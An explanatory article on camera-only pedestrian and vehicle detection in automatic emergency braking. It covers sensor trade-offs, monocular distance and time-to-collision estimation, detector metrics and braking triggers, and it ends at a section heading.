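# Camera-only pedestrian and vehicle detection in automatic emergency braking, and what bad weather does to it

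## Automatic emergency braking and the single forward camera

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes by itself, or adds to the driver's braking, when a collision is imminent. Honda describes the system on its 2006 Acura RL as the first on a mass-produced car, and nearly every new car in the United States now has one. To sense what is ahead, many cars combine a camera behind the windscreen with a radar unit behind the grille or bumper, while others rely on a single camera. A single-camera car can brake automatically only for what its software finds in the image, and rain, fog, snow, glare and darkness make that image worse.

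The US federal standard for AEB, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, does not yet bind manufacturers. It defines AEB as any system that detects an imminent collision with vehicles, objects or road users in or near the car's path and controls the brakes to "avoid or mitigate" it. Mitigation matters because a car that hits a pedestrian at 20 km/h instead of 50 km/h does far less harm. In the *Collision Avoidance Assist* chapter of its Model S manual, Tesla tells owners that AEB is meant to make an impact less severe and that they should never depend on it to avoid one.

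### The last seconds before a crash

A forward collision warning (FCW), typically a sound and a visual signal, usually alerts the driver to an imminent collision before the car brakes. *Collision Mitigation Braking System (CMBS)*, a page of Honda's US owner's manual, describes three stages. In the first, a visual alert flashes, and a sound joins it if the gap to the vehicle ahead keeps shrinking. In the second, the car adds light braking to the alerts. In the third, once the software classifies the collision as unavoidable, the car brakes hard. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van leaves no time for this sequence, and Honda warns that the system may skip earlier stages.

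Automatic braking can also supplement the driver's own braking. According to Ford's *Pre-Collision Assist with Automatic Emergency Braking*, when the driver's response is too weak, the car precharges the brakes and makes the brake assist more sensitive, so that the brakes respond fully once the driver presses the pedal. If the driver still does nothing, the car can brake on its own. The driver can override AEB on Tesla's Model S, which releases the brakes if the driver steers sharply, accelerates hard, or presses and releases the brake pedal. It also releases them when the software no longer detects the object ahead, so intermittent detection in heavy rain could cut the braking short.

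Pedestrian AEB responds to people on foot as well as to vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, explained on an archived page, *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking*, that this is a different problem from preventing rear-end crashes. A car ahead usually travels in the same lane and direction, while a pedestrian often crosses the road and so may enter the car's path from the side with little warning. A car can have AEB without pedestrian AEB, and a buyer may not notice the difference on a specification sheet.

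Automatic emergency braking works in four steps. Software first detects a pedestrian or vehicle and marks the part of each camera image that contains it. It then uses several successive images to measure how far away the object is and how fast the gap is closing. Next, it decides whether the object is in the car's path or about to enter it, and whether the driver is already avoiding it. Finally, the brakes build up pressure and the tyres slow the car. Every step takes time, and at 50 km/h the car travels almost 14 metres each second.

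The usual measure of urgency is time to collision (TTC), the seconds left before impact if both parties keep their present speed and path. For two vehicles in the same lane, TTC is the distance between them divided by the difference between their speeds. The US standard turns this relation round to fix where a test begins. The starting distance is

L₀ = TTC₀ × (V_SV − V_LV),

where V_SV is the speed of the car under test, V_LV is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and TTC₀ is 5.0 seconds. A car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 80 km/h therefore starts its test run 111 metres away. If the vehicle ahead is moving at 20 km/h, the distance drops to 83 metres. An error in measured distance carries straight over into TTC. Suppose the software places a pedestrian 10 per cent too far away when the true TTC is 2 seconds. It will then calculate 2.2 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h that waits for the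 calculated figure to reach 2 seconds will brake about 2.5 metres late.

AEB can fail in two opposite ways. A miss is a real pedestrian or vehicle that the system fails to detect, or detects too late to brake for. Unwanted braking, also called false activation or phantom braking, is braking for an object that is absent or poses no threat. Tesla warns Model S owners of both, and Honda lists ordinary situations in which its system may brake when a collision is unlikely, such as driving under a low structure at high speed or passing guard rails on a curve. In the US standard's false-activation tests, AEB must add less than 0.25 g to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce. (One g is the acceleration of a falling object, and hard braking on a dry road reaches roughly 0.8 to 1 g.) Engineers cannot simply tune one error away, because software that brakes on weaker evidence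 misses fewer pedestrians but brakes more often for harmless things such as shadows.

### What each sensor measures

Perception from a single camera is called monocular vision. The camera records brightness and colour in fine detail, which makes it good at telling a pedestrian from a signpost, but it does not record distance. A child 1.2 metres tall at 20 metres fills the same height in the image as an adult 1.8 metres tall at 30 metres, so software has to infer the distance from other clues. Honda lists rain, fog, snow, low sun, spray from the vehicle ahead and darkness among the conditions in which its camera may fail to detect road users correctly.

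A stereo pair is two cameras mounted a fixed distance apart. A near object shifts more between the two images than a far one, and software calculates distance from the size of the shift. The calculation quickly loses precision at long range. Bad weather tends to degrade both images together, because the cameras work in the same light and air, and usually behind the same windscreen.

Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance from the echo's delay and closing speed from its change in frequency. In a diagram of its more elaborate Honda SENSING 360 system, Honda assigns speed and distance to the radar units and identifying obstacle types to the camera. Radar has trouble separating neighbouring objects and distinguishing stationary ones from the background. Rain and fog weaken its signal much less than they weaken a camera image, but snow or rain covering the radar can limit or disable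 AEB, according to Hyundai's *Forward Collision-Avoidance Assist malfunction and limitations*, a page of the 2025 Tucson manual.

Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their reflections to build a three-dimensional map of points. Reddy and Liu (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography*, say it is accurate to the centimetre at more than 100 metres. Because lidar supplies its own light, it works well at night, but fog, heavy rain and falling snow scatter the pulses and shorten its range.

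A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm bodies give off, so a pedestrian can stand out in complete darkness. Like an ordinary single camera, it does not measure distance directly. Headlight glare has little effect on it, but thick fog and heavy rain absorb some of the radiation, and a pedestrian in wet clothing or on a hot day may be nearly the same temperature as the background.

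Sensor fusion combines the outputs of different kinds of sensor into one estimate. AEB systems that use it usually pair a camera with radar, because the camera identifies the object and the radar measures its distance. A camera-only system detects what is ahead without radar, lidar or any other ranging sensor.

### Why some makers choose one camera

Cost is the most obvious reason to use a single camera. Reddy and Liu put a camera at 20 to 50 dollars in production volumes, a radar unit at 100 to 300 dollars and an automotive lidar at 500 to 5,000 dollars. These figures are rough, and Reddy and Liu are themselves proposing a single-camera method, but the order of the prices is not in doubt. Their claim that the camera is the only sensor feasible for every consumer vehicle goes too far. Hyundai fits a front radar to the Tucson, an ordinary family car, and Hyundai's *Forward Collision-Avoidance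 Assist (FCA)*, from a 2026 manual, also shows a front camera and a front radar working together.

A camera is easy to fit as well. Reddy and Liu estimate that it draws under 2 watts, against 10 to 20 watts for lidar, and it takes up no room in the bumper. In the 2026 Honda Prelude, the camera sits behind the rear-view mirror, according to *Front Wide View Camera*, a page from the car's UK manual. Because the camera looks through the windscreen, a crack or a film of dirt within its view can interfere with it, and Honda asks owners to have a dealer recalibrate it after replacing the glass.

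A car with only a radar would struggle to distinguish a pedestrian from a post, and it could not read lane markings or speed limit signs. A maker that wants those functions must fit a camera anyway, and may question whether it still needs the radar. Honda dropped the radar from the 11th-generation Civic, replacing a radar and a camera with one camera and a faster processor. Honda says the new system covers a wider field of view and identifies pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles more quickly and accurately.

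But that comparison is with Honda's older hardware, so it does not show that removing the radar improved anything. Honda Cars Philippines' *Safety for Everyone* describes a later CR-V that kept its radar, while better sensors widened the camera's field of view from 50 to 90 degrees and the radar's to 120 degrees. It remains disputed whether software can make up for a missing radar, especially in bad weather.

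### Cars with camera-only AEB

The Honda Civic is the clearest current example of a car with a single forward camera and no radar. Honda Cars Philippines' *Safer Drives with the Honda SENSING* describes the 11th-generation car as using a monocular camera "while eliminating the radar", and I-CAR, an American training organisation for collision repairers, tells technicians that Civics from 2022 to the present have no millimetre-wave radar behind the front bumper. *2026 Honda Civic*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, rates the standard system "acceptable", the second-highest of four grades, for both vehicles and pedestrians. Honda sells both radar-equipped and camera-only versions under the Honda SENSING name, so the badge does not show which version a car has.

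Kia offers both designs too. The *Driver assistance system* contents page in one Kia owner's manual lists separate chapters for "Front Camera Only" and "Sensor Fusion". The camera-only version's capabilities have varied by model. Kia's *Forward Collision-Avoidance Assist (FCA) (Front view camera only)* chapter for the 2022 Seltos says the system detects vehicles and pedestrians, while the chapter of the same name for the 2022 Soul says the function does not operate for pedestrians or cyclists.

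Tesla's camera-only cars use several cameras rather than one. Tesla states that Model 3 and Model Y cars for Europe and the Middle East have no radar and rely on a suite of cameras. *After Model 3, Y Tesla Removes Radar From Model S, X* (Nedelea, 2022) reports that the company removed radar from the Model S and Model X in February 2022, which completed the change across its range at the time.

Subaru's EyeSight system originally used only stereo cameras, and the generation introduced with the Levorg added a front radar, according to MarkLines' industry report *Subaru's new-generation EyeSight* (2021). Subaru of Kennesaw, a dealer, says that every Subaru has two forward cameras and that some models have a third. Evidence from a Tesla or a Subaru is relevant to how cameras perform in bad weather, but it does not transfer directly to a car with one camera, because a stereo pair measures distance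 in a way that a single camera cannot.

### How common AEB has become

AEB spread through the American market before any law required it. In 2016 IIHS and NHTSA brokered a voluntary commitment in which 20 manufacturers pledged to fit AEB to at least 95 per cent of their cars, SUVs, pickups and vans. The deadline was 2023 for vehicles with a gross weight rating of up to 8,500 pounds (about 3,900 kg) and 2026 for those of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kg). IIHS announced on 2 December 2026 that the manufacturers had met the final goal (*Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, 2026). Only five of the 20 sell vehicles in the heavier class, and Stellantis was the last of them to finish. It fitted AEB to every such vehicle it built in the year to 31 August 2026.

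According to an earlier count from a partnership between carmakers and federal regulators, more than 94 per cent of new vehicles in 2023 had AEB (Michigan Public, 2024). Both figures cover only new vehicles, and older cars without AEB will stay on the road for years. Neither figure separates camera-only cars from cars with radar.

The commitment also set a low performance standard. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph (16 km/h) in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph (19 and 40 km/h), or by 5 mph (8 km/h) in both. The warning had to meet some of NHTSA's timing requirements. The criteria included no pedestrian test, so a car that counts towards the 95 per cent may still brake poorly for a pedestrian on a wet night. However, IIHS notes that today's systems can typically detect pedestrians and that many perform far above the minimum.

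### Emergency braking and continuous driver assistance

Many cars with AEB also have functions that control speed or steering for minutes or hours at a time, such as adaptive cruise control, which keeps a chosen gap behind the vehicle ahead, and lane centring. The engineering body SAE publishes the widely used levels of driving automation. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes AEB from those levels because AEB intervenes only for a moment in a hazardous situation and does not perform the driving task on a sustained basis.

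Tesla also classes AEB and FCW as active safety features, and Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and Autosteer as part of Autopilot. But the functions share hardware. The Civic uses a single camera for both adaptive cruise control and emergency braking, so fog that hides a stopped car from one function may well hide it from the other.

For that reason, failures under continuous assistance are limited but useful evidence about camera-only AEB. If a car on cruise control drives into a stationary vehicle in fog, the crash may result from a detection failure that would also have prevented AEB from working. Unwanted braking is harder to interpret. Adaptive cruise control slows the car routinely, often for a vehicle still far off, whereas AEB acts only when a collision looks imminent. A sudden slowdown on cruise control may therefore have nothing to do with AEB, so a count of such complaints does not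 show how often AEB brakes without cause.

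## How one camera finds road users and measures their distance

In clear weather, neural networks now reliably find fully visible people in a camera image. Measuring their distance is harder, because an error of a few pixels in the image becomes an error of several metres on the road.

### From exposure to confirmed object

For each image, the sensor collects light during an exposure of a few thousandths of a second, or longer in the dark. Bright sky and the dark underside of a car can appear in the same scene, so automotive cameras often capture a high dynamic range, which keeps detail in both. The camera in Reddy and Liu's licence-plate study covers 120 decibels, a ratio of about a million to one between the brightest and darkest light it can record. It delivers 25 images, or frames, per second at full resolution.

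The lens determines how many pixels a distant pedestrian fills. Engineers express its focal length in pixels by dividing the length in millimetres by the width of one pixel on the sensor. An 11.9 mm lens over pixels 3 micrometres wide has a focal length of 3,967 pixels, which drops to 1,763 when software shrinks the image from 2,880 to 1,280 pixels across. A longer focal length enlarges distant objects but narrows the view. With the lenses that Reddy and Liu list, an adult 1.75 metres tall at 40 metres would be about 106 pixels tall in the smaller image through the 30-degree lens and 29 through the 120-degree one. A maker that widens the view to catch people stepping off the kerb therefore loses detail further down the road, unless it also fits a sensor with more pixels.

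A neural network then searches the frame for pedestrians and vehicles. Engineers train it on thousands of images in which people have drawn boxes around these road users, adjusting the network's internal settings until its boxes match the drawn ones. For a new frame, it produces a list of candidate boxes, each with a class, such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Boxes scored 0.8 may be right more or less than 80 per cent of the time, so the score is not a true probability. Several candidates often cover the same person, so many systems keep only the highest-scoring one. The software also discards every box that scores below a set threshold.

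One frame is weak evidence for an emergency stop, so a tracker links the boxes from frame to frame. The tracker is usually a Kalman filter, which predicts where the object should be next, then averages the prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less noisy. The filter in Reddy and Liu's system tracks the distance and closing speed of one vehicle ahead. When no measurement arrives, it continues on prediction alone, but after more than 25 such frames, about a second, the system suppresses collision warnings. If a measurement is at least 2 metres from the prediction and well outside the expected error, the software treats this as another car cutting in, restarts the track and withholds warnings for 0.4 seconds. The pause prevents false alarms from an unreliable closing speed, but a car at 80 km/h covers almost 9 metres in that time.

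The system confirms an object once its track has lasted long enough, for example once the detector has found it in three of five successive frames. This rule removes a reflection that appears in one frame but keeps a pedestrian whom the detector loses for a moment. Misses are not random, since a parked car that hides a pedestrian in one frame usually still hides them in the next. Extra frames therefore help much less than they would if misses were random. In that case, a detector that missed one frame in ten would miss five in a row only once in 100,000 attempts.

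### What the confidence threshold trades away

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes drawn by people. They divide the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover, a ratio called intersection over union. They commonly count a pedestrian detection as correct if this ratio is 0.5 or more. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and the miss rate is the share it misses. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct. In 3,263 frames of licence-plate tests, Reddy and Liu counted 2,640 correct detections, 158 false ones and 270 misses, which gives a precision of 94.3 per cent and a recall of 90.7 per cent.

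Such figures apply only at the threshold used to measure them. In a set of images containing 100 pedestrians, a detector with a threshold of 0.3 might find 95 of them and report 20 false detections. At 0.7 it might find 80 and report two false detections. Raising the threshold would then reduce recall from 95 to 80 per cent and increase precision from 83 to 98 per cent. A car using the lower threshold would be more likely to brake unnecessarily but less likely to hit someone it had failed to detect.

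Average precision measures a detector's performance across many thresholds instead of one. Researchers gradually lower the threshold, plot precision against recall, and take roughly the area under the curve. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent. Pedestrian studies often use the log-average miss rate instead, which averages the miss rate on a logarithmic scale over nine settings, from one false detection per 100 images to one per image. A lower figure is better. Even the strictest of these settings allows far too many false detections to control the brakes directly. At 25 frames a second, one false detection per 100 images means one every four seconds, and the tracker and the check on the car's path have to remove nearly all of them.

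Both measures also count every miss equally, however dangerous it would be. A child 10 metres ahead counts the same as an adult on a distant pavement. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), some of whom are engineers at the carmaker Stellantis, argue that the usual metrics make it impossible to evaluate a detector for its intended use. They use pixel-by-pixel outlines of the street scene to sort errors into categories, then calculate a filtered miss rate from them. This makes it easier to see why a detector failed than a single average does.

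### Clear-weather results for pedestrians

Even in good light, detection depends heavily on how much of a pedestrian is visible. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) trained YOLOv8, a widely used detector, on KITTI, a set of daytime images from German roads. It reached an average precision of 88.1 per cent on KITTI's pedestrians, and missed 3 per cent of those in full view, 10 per cent of those partly hidden and 27 per cent of those largely hidden.

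The same detector's average precision fell to 44.8 per cent on 350 street images that the researchers labelled in Lagos. A version trained on CityPersons, a more varied set of European city scenes, scored 73.6 per cent on the Lagos images, slightly more than on its own test set. The datasets differ in camera and labelling as well as location, so the comparison does not isolate the cause, but it does show that a clear-weather score on one dataset is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar streets.

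Distant pedestrians also give the detector few pixels to work with. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026, *Descriptor*) present driving images taken around Grenoble with paired ordinary and thermal cameras. They calculated that an adult 1.75 metres tall, standing 50 metres away, would be about 29 pixels tall in one of their thermal cameras and 41 in the other. A child one metre tall at that distance would be about 16.5 and 23.3 pixels tall. More than 35 per cent of the people labelled in their thermal test images are 29 pixels tall or smaller.

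### Distance from the road surface

The oldest method for a single camera assumes that the road is flat. The further away a point on the road is, the closer it appears to the horizon, so its position in the image gives its distance:

Z = fH / (y − y_horizon)

Here Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels and H the camera's height above the road. The image row y is where the tyres or shoes meet the road, and y_horizon is the row of the horizon. Stein, Mano and Shashua (2003, *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*) worked out how this geometry limits the accuracy of distance and closing speed measurements. Their work belongs to the early research behind Mobileye, the Israeli maker of driver-assistance cameras, and a test vehicle drove thousands of highway miles with the system.

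Take a camera with a focal length of 1,400 pixels, mounted 1.3 metres above the road, and a pedestrian 40 metres away. The pedestrian's shoes appear 1,400 × 1.3 / 40 = 45.5 pixels below the horizon. If the software places them one pixel too high, it divides by 44.5 instead and calculates 40.9 metres, an error of 0.9 metres. The error grows with the square of the distance:

ΔZ ≈ Z² × Δy / (fH)

The same one-pixel mistake therefore costs about 0.2 metres at 20 metres and 3.5 metres at 80 metres.

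A tilt of the camera causes a larger error. When a car brakes or crosses a bump, its nose dips or rises and the horizon moves in the image. In this example, a pitch error of 0.2 degrees shifts the horizon by 4.9 pixels, and the calculated distance to a pedestrian 40 metres away becomes 44.8 or 36.1 metres, depending on the direction. Reddy and Liu cite errors above 10 per cent from a pitch of 2 degrees, but at 40 metres a tenth of that angle can cause an error that large. A pitch of 2 degrees would move the horizon by 49 pixels, which is more than the gap between the horizon and the pedestrian's shoes.

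The software therefore has to keep re-estimating where the horizon is. *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images* (Stein, Ferencz and Avni, 2007), a Mobileye patent application, describes several ways to do this. The software can use the point on the horizon where lane markings appear to converge, the movement of road points through the image, which follows a pattern that depends on the car's speed, or an inertial sensor that measures pitch directly. To locate the bottom of a vehicle, the software looks for the dark shadow beneath it by day and for a patch of headlight-lit road at night.

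The method fails badly when something hides the point of contact. Ulurak and Kıraç (2026), in *MonoMIP*, give the error from treating a point at height h above the road as if it lay on the surface:

ΔZ = Z × h / (H − h)

With their camera height of 1.65 metres, the estimated distance to a point half a metre above the road and 30 metres away is about 13 metres too long. In the example above, if a parked car hid the pedestrian's legs to the same height and the software mistook the lowest visible part of the body for the feet, it would place the pedestrian at 65 metres instead of 40.

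### Distance from a known size

Software can avoid the horizon altogether if it knows how large the object really is:

Z = fW / w

W is the object's real width and w is its width in pixels. A car 1.8 metres wide at 40 metres is 63 pixels wide in the image, and a one-pixel error changes the calculated distance by about 0.6 metres. But real widths vary, and Reddy and Liu put the difference in width between a compact car and a full-size SUV at more than 400 mm. If the software uses a width of 1.8 metres for a vehicle that is 2 metres wide, it calculates a distance of 36 metres instead of 40.

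The patent application by Stein and colleagues combines the two formulas. The ground-plane method gives a rough distance in each frame, and the software calculates the vehicle's real width from that distance and the width in pixels. Because the real width stays constant as the distance changes, a Kalman filter can smooth the width estimates over many frames. The software then puts the smoothed width into the known-size formula to calculate the distance again. This removes much of the frame-to-frame noise from bumps and badly placed edges. It cannot remove a lasting error, such as the wrong camera height, because the same error affects every frame.

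For pedestrians, the application uses height instead, since a person's width in the image changes as they turn. The 1.75-metre adult at 40 metres is about 61 pixels tall, and an error of one pixel shifts the estimated distance by about 0.7 metres. Uncertainty about the person's real height causes a larger error. Onyenweaku and colleagues found a spread of about 6 per cent in the apparent stature of fully visible KITTI pedestrians, which amounts to roughly 2.6 metres at the same distance. Children fall well outside that spread. If the software assumed a height of 1.75 metres for a 1.2-metre child at 40 metres, it would estimate the distance as 58 metres.

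### Time to collision without distance

TTC is easier to measure than distance, because an approaching object grows in the image. Suppose its size in pixels is s = fW/Z and the gap closes at a steady speed v. The size then grows at a rate of ds/dt = fWv/Z². Dividing one by the other removes the focal length and the real size:

TTC = s / (ds/dt) = Z / v

The software can compute time to collision (TTC) without the distance, the width of the vehicle or the height of the camera. The highway warning system in *Forward collision warning with a single camera* (Dagan, Mano and colleagues, 2004) used this principle to compute TTC and a possible collision course directly from the size and position of vehicles in the image.

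The growth is small, and therefore hard to measure accurately, while there is still plenty of time to brake. A car at 50 km/h is 2.9 seconds from a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. With the example camera running at 25 frames a second, the pedestrian's image grows by only 0.9 pixels per frame, or 4.6 pixels over five frame intervals. If the software's height measurements at the start and end of those five intervals are each half a pixel off, in opposite directions, it finds a growth of 3.6 or 5.6 pixels. It then calculates a TTC of 3.6 or 2.3 seconds, when the true average over the interval is 2.8. A longer interval would make the result steadier but delay it. At 20 metres the image grows by 3.5 pixels per frame, so the measurement improves quickly as the car gets closer.

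The formula also assumes a constant closing speed, so it gives too long a time if the vehicle ahead is braking hard. Reddy and Liu use image growth to check their tracker. Their software flags an inconsistency if the closing speed from the Kalman filter and the speed from the growth of the number-plate characters differ by more than about 0.5 metres per second.

### Learned depth and 3D detection

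Newer software uses a depth network, which is trained on images with known distances or on video, to estimate how far away the surface at each pixel is. The network can combine many cues, including texture, perspective and the usual size of objects. Some networks produce only relative depth, which ranks surfaces from near to far without giving distances in metres, so the software must find the scale some other way.

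These networks can misjudge distance badly on an unfamiliar camera. Reddy and Liu ran three of them without further training on 1,500 frames from suburban Michigan under an overcast sky. At 10 metres, ZoeDepth was wrong by 14.2 per cent on average and Depth Anything by 18.7 per cent. MiDaS, a relative-depth network that they scaled to metres with their own method, was wrong by 6.1 per cent. A carmaker would train its network on images from its own camera, so a production system should do better than this. Onyenweaku and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulation with a camera only 15 cm above the ground, where a depth network that had worked on KITTI gave distances several times too large. Speed is also a problem. Even a small version of the network took about six seconds per frame on their laptop's processor at the default image size, so production cars need lighter networks, dedicated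 chips or both.

Monocular 3D detection finds objects and estimates their distance in a single task. For each object, the network predicts a box in space, with a centre, three dimensions and an orientation. In *Adaptive Dual Uncertainty Optimization*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) call depth the main bottleneck. Many detectors therefore make several depth estimates, some from geometry and one by direct prediction, and average them, giving the least uncertain ones the most weight.

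These networks still use the old formulas. Ulurak and Kıraç's detector calculates fH/h from an object's predicted height in metres (H) and its height in pixels (h), then adds a learned correction. It also projects image features onto four horizontal planes, from the road up to 1.4 metres above it, which reduces the error from assuming that everything lies on the road surface. It ranks detections by their confidence score divided by the uncertainty of their depth, so a clearly visible car ranks lower if its distance is uncertain.

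In *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found a systematic error in the height formula, which gives the distance to the near side of an object, while the benchmarks use the distance to its centre. For a car 4.5 metres long seen from behind, the gap is about 2.2 metres. Their detector adds a correction based on the object's predicted size and orientation. The correction matters for benchmark scores, but an AEB system needs the distance to the nearest part of the car ahead, which is close to what the uncorrected formula gives.

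Scores in 3D detection look low. On KITTI's official test, Ulurak and Kıraç report an average precision of 21.7 per cent for cars of moderate difficulty. Zhang and colleagues report 30.3 per cent for easy cars, which are large in the image and fully visible, and 17.8 per cent for hard ones. The main reason is that a detection counts as correct only if the predicted and real boxes overlap by at least 70 per cent of their combined volume. At 40 metres, placing a 4.5-metre car just 2 per cent (0.8 metres) too far away makes the detection wrong, even if everything else is right.

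In the Waymo dataset, recorded in American cities and mostly in fair weather, such precision disappears quickly with distance. *Towards Intrinsic-Aware Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2026) compares its new detector, MonoIA, with an earlier one, MonoDGP, at the 70 per cent overlap. *Mono3DV* (2026) gives results for MonoDGP at the looser 50 per cent overlap.

| Detector and required overlap | Source | Under 30 m | 30–50 m | Over 50 m |
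|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDGP, 50% | *Mono3DV* | 31.1% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| MonoDGP, 70% | *Towards Intrinsic-Aware Monocular 3D Object Detection* | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| MonoIA, 70% | *Towards Intrinsic-Aware Monocular 3D Object Detection* | 8.5% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

*Average precision for vehicles, by distance from the camera.*

The detector probably found most of the vehicles counted as failures but placed them a metre or more out, since relaxing the required overlap from 70 to 50 per cent raises MonoDGP's score between 30 and 50 metres about sevenfold. The figures therefore do not mean that a camera misses 99 per cent of vehicles beyond 50 metres. An AEB system can tolerate larger errors at these distances, as long as the estimate improves before it has to brake.

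### Licence plates as a ruler

Reddy and Liu try to solve the problem of unknown size by using the characters on American licence plates, which have a standard height in each state, from 63 mm in Texas and Tennessee to 72 mm in Michigan. The software finds the plate, straightens its image, identifies the state and measures the average height of the characters. It then uses that measurement and the state's standard height in the known-size formula to calculate the distance. When something briefly hides the plate, a depth network estimates the distance instead.

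In tests with parked cars, the average error was 2.3 per cent at 10 metres and 2.8 per cent at 20 metres. When the software used the national average character height instead of the state's own, the errors rose to 5.2 and 6.2 per cent. On a 60-second drive, the plate method alone gave no distance in 8 per cent of frames. Adding the depth network made the output continuous, with an error of 2.8 per cent at 10 metres.

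The results are good at short range, but the tests stop where emergency braking becomes most demanding, since a car at 80 km/h covers 20 metres in 0.9 seconds. With the main lens at the working resolution, a character on a Michigan licence plate is only about 6 pixels tall at that distance. A one-pixel error would change the estimated distance by about 15 per cent, so the method relies on averaging over several characters. The displayed output ran at about one frame a second with the depth network and eight without it.

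Reddy and Liu found that tilting the camera by 3 degrees raised the error at 10 metres to 9.8 per cent, and that their correction reduced it to 1.9 per cent. But the correction multiplies the distance by the cosine of the tilt, which at 3 degrees changes it by only 0.14 per cent, so something else must account for most of the improvement. The method also cannot measure the distance to pedestrians, because they carry no object of standard size.

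### Why pedestrians are harder than cars

At 40 metres, a person half a metre wide appears about 18 pixels wide in the example camera's image, while a car appears 63 pixels wide. The person covers about a third as many pixels in total as the car, and some of the pixels in the box around the person show background between the legs and beside the arms.

A pedestrian's pose can also affect detection. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares how often detectors miss pedestrians with different leg positions, elbow positions and body orientations. Detectors still missed the same poses more often when the test included only people more than 110 pixels tall, so small size does not explain the differences. For the best detector, Cascade R-CNN, almost all the gaps were below 1 percentage point, except where something hid the lower body. But that result used a confidence threshold of zero, which accepts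 every candidate box and would be useless for controlling brakes.

A car ahead changes speed fairly smoothly, which suits a tracker that assumes constant velocity, but a crossing pedestrian can stop, turn or start running within a step. The most dangerous pedestrians also move least in the image. If a car travels at 50 km/h and a pedestrian 40 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side walks towards its path at 5 km/h, they will meet. Until they do, the pedestrian stays about 140 pixels from the centre of the image and only appears larger. To work out the walking speed, the software has to multiply that sideways position by the estimated distance, so an error in distance becomes an error in the predicted path.

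Parked cars, street furniture and other people often hide part of a pedestrian. Onyenweaku and colleagues propose detecting this by comparing two distance estimates. The height of the box gives the distance to the person, while a depth network tends to give the distance to the nearest surface in the box, which may be the object in front. For one partly hidden pedestrian, the box height gave 20.8 metres and the depth network gave 13.6. Given one heavily hidden and one fully visible pedestrian, the method identified the hidden one about 91 per cent of the time. It works only for people the detector has already found, and the researchers did not test it at night or in rain.

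The comparison depends on a box that covers the whole body, including any part the camera cannot see. On KITTI, most of the detector's boxes had nearly the right height. But 15 per cent of the boxes around largely hidden pedestrians were more than 10 per cent too short, compared with 1 per cent for pedestrians in full view. A box that is 10 per cent too short makes a pedestrian 40 metres away seem 44 metres away, so the car may brake late.

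## When the system brakes, and what a late detection costs

AEB software waits until a crash looks both likely and close before making an emergency stop. People wait at kerbs, cross well ahead of the car and walk along the pavement on the outside of a bend, and a car that braked hard for all of them would be undrivable. This wait leaves little time to spare if the camera detects a pedestrian late.

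### Deciding what is in the way

The software predicts the strip of road the car is about to cover, usually by assuming that the driver will hold the present speed and rate of turn. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) sets out the logic for an automated test vehicle whose software already knows its planned path. The method traces all four corners of the vehicle along that path, because the front corner swings wide in a tight turn. In simulated turns at up to 30 km/h, with an obstacle at the outer edge of the path, the vehicle always stopped in time. With a cruder four-sided zone, it detected the obstacle too late and hit it in 36 per cent of trials. The vehicle uses lidar, but the same rule could also use a camera's noisier distance estimates.

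The object must also still be in the car's path when the car arrives. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h crosses the full width of a car in less than two seconds, so someone in the middle of the lane when the car is three seconds away will normally be out of its path by the time it arrives. Pan and colleagues' software multiplies the pedestrian's sideways speed by the time to arrival, and does not brake if the result lies outside the corridor.

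Drivers do not always continue as they are, however. *BLInD* (2026) presents a network that predicts a set of paths the driver might take, and tests it with a rule that triggers braking only if every path ends in a collision. If the driver could plausibly steer round a parked car, the system does not brake. The rule reduces unwanted braking but also delays braking for a driver who has not seen the danger.

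### Deciding when it is urgent

The simplest trigger is a fixed time to collision. *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021) gives 2 seconds as the usual threshold. A fixed time suits some speeds better than others, as the deceleration needed to stop before a stationary object makes clear:

a_req = v² / (2d)

Here v is the car's speed and d is the distance to the object. At a TTC of 2 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h is 28 metres away and must brake at only 3.5 m/s² to stop in time, which is firm but ordinary braking. At 130 km/h it must brake at 9 m/s², about the most that good tyres can deliver on a dry road.

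Many systems therefore use the required deceleration itself. Pan and colleagues divide it by the deceleration available, which they set at 7.5 m/s². A ratio of 1 means only full braking, applied at once, will prevent the crash. Because real brakes do not respond at once, the simulation includes 0.2 seconds of dead time and a further 0.15 seconds for the braking to build up. The software therefore also calculates how much longer it can wait, and commands a stop when that time no longer exceeds the brake delay plus a margin.

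*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) describes a much earlier trigger, built for a simulated self-driving car. It uses one front camera and the flat-road method of measuring distance. Before applying the formula above, the software subtracts 2.5 metres from the measured distance to leave a gap, and the distance the car travels in 0.4 seconds to allow for delays. It then brakes if the required deceleration exceeds 3 m/s². At 50 km/h, it starts braking about 40 metres from a stationary car, although full braking on a dry road could start less than 11 metres away and still prevent the crash.

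### Warning, partial braking and confirmation

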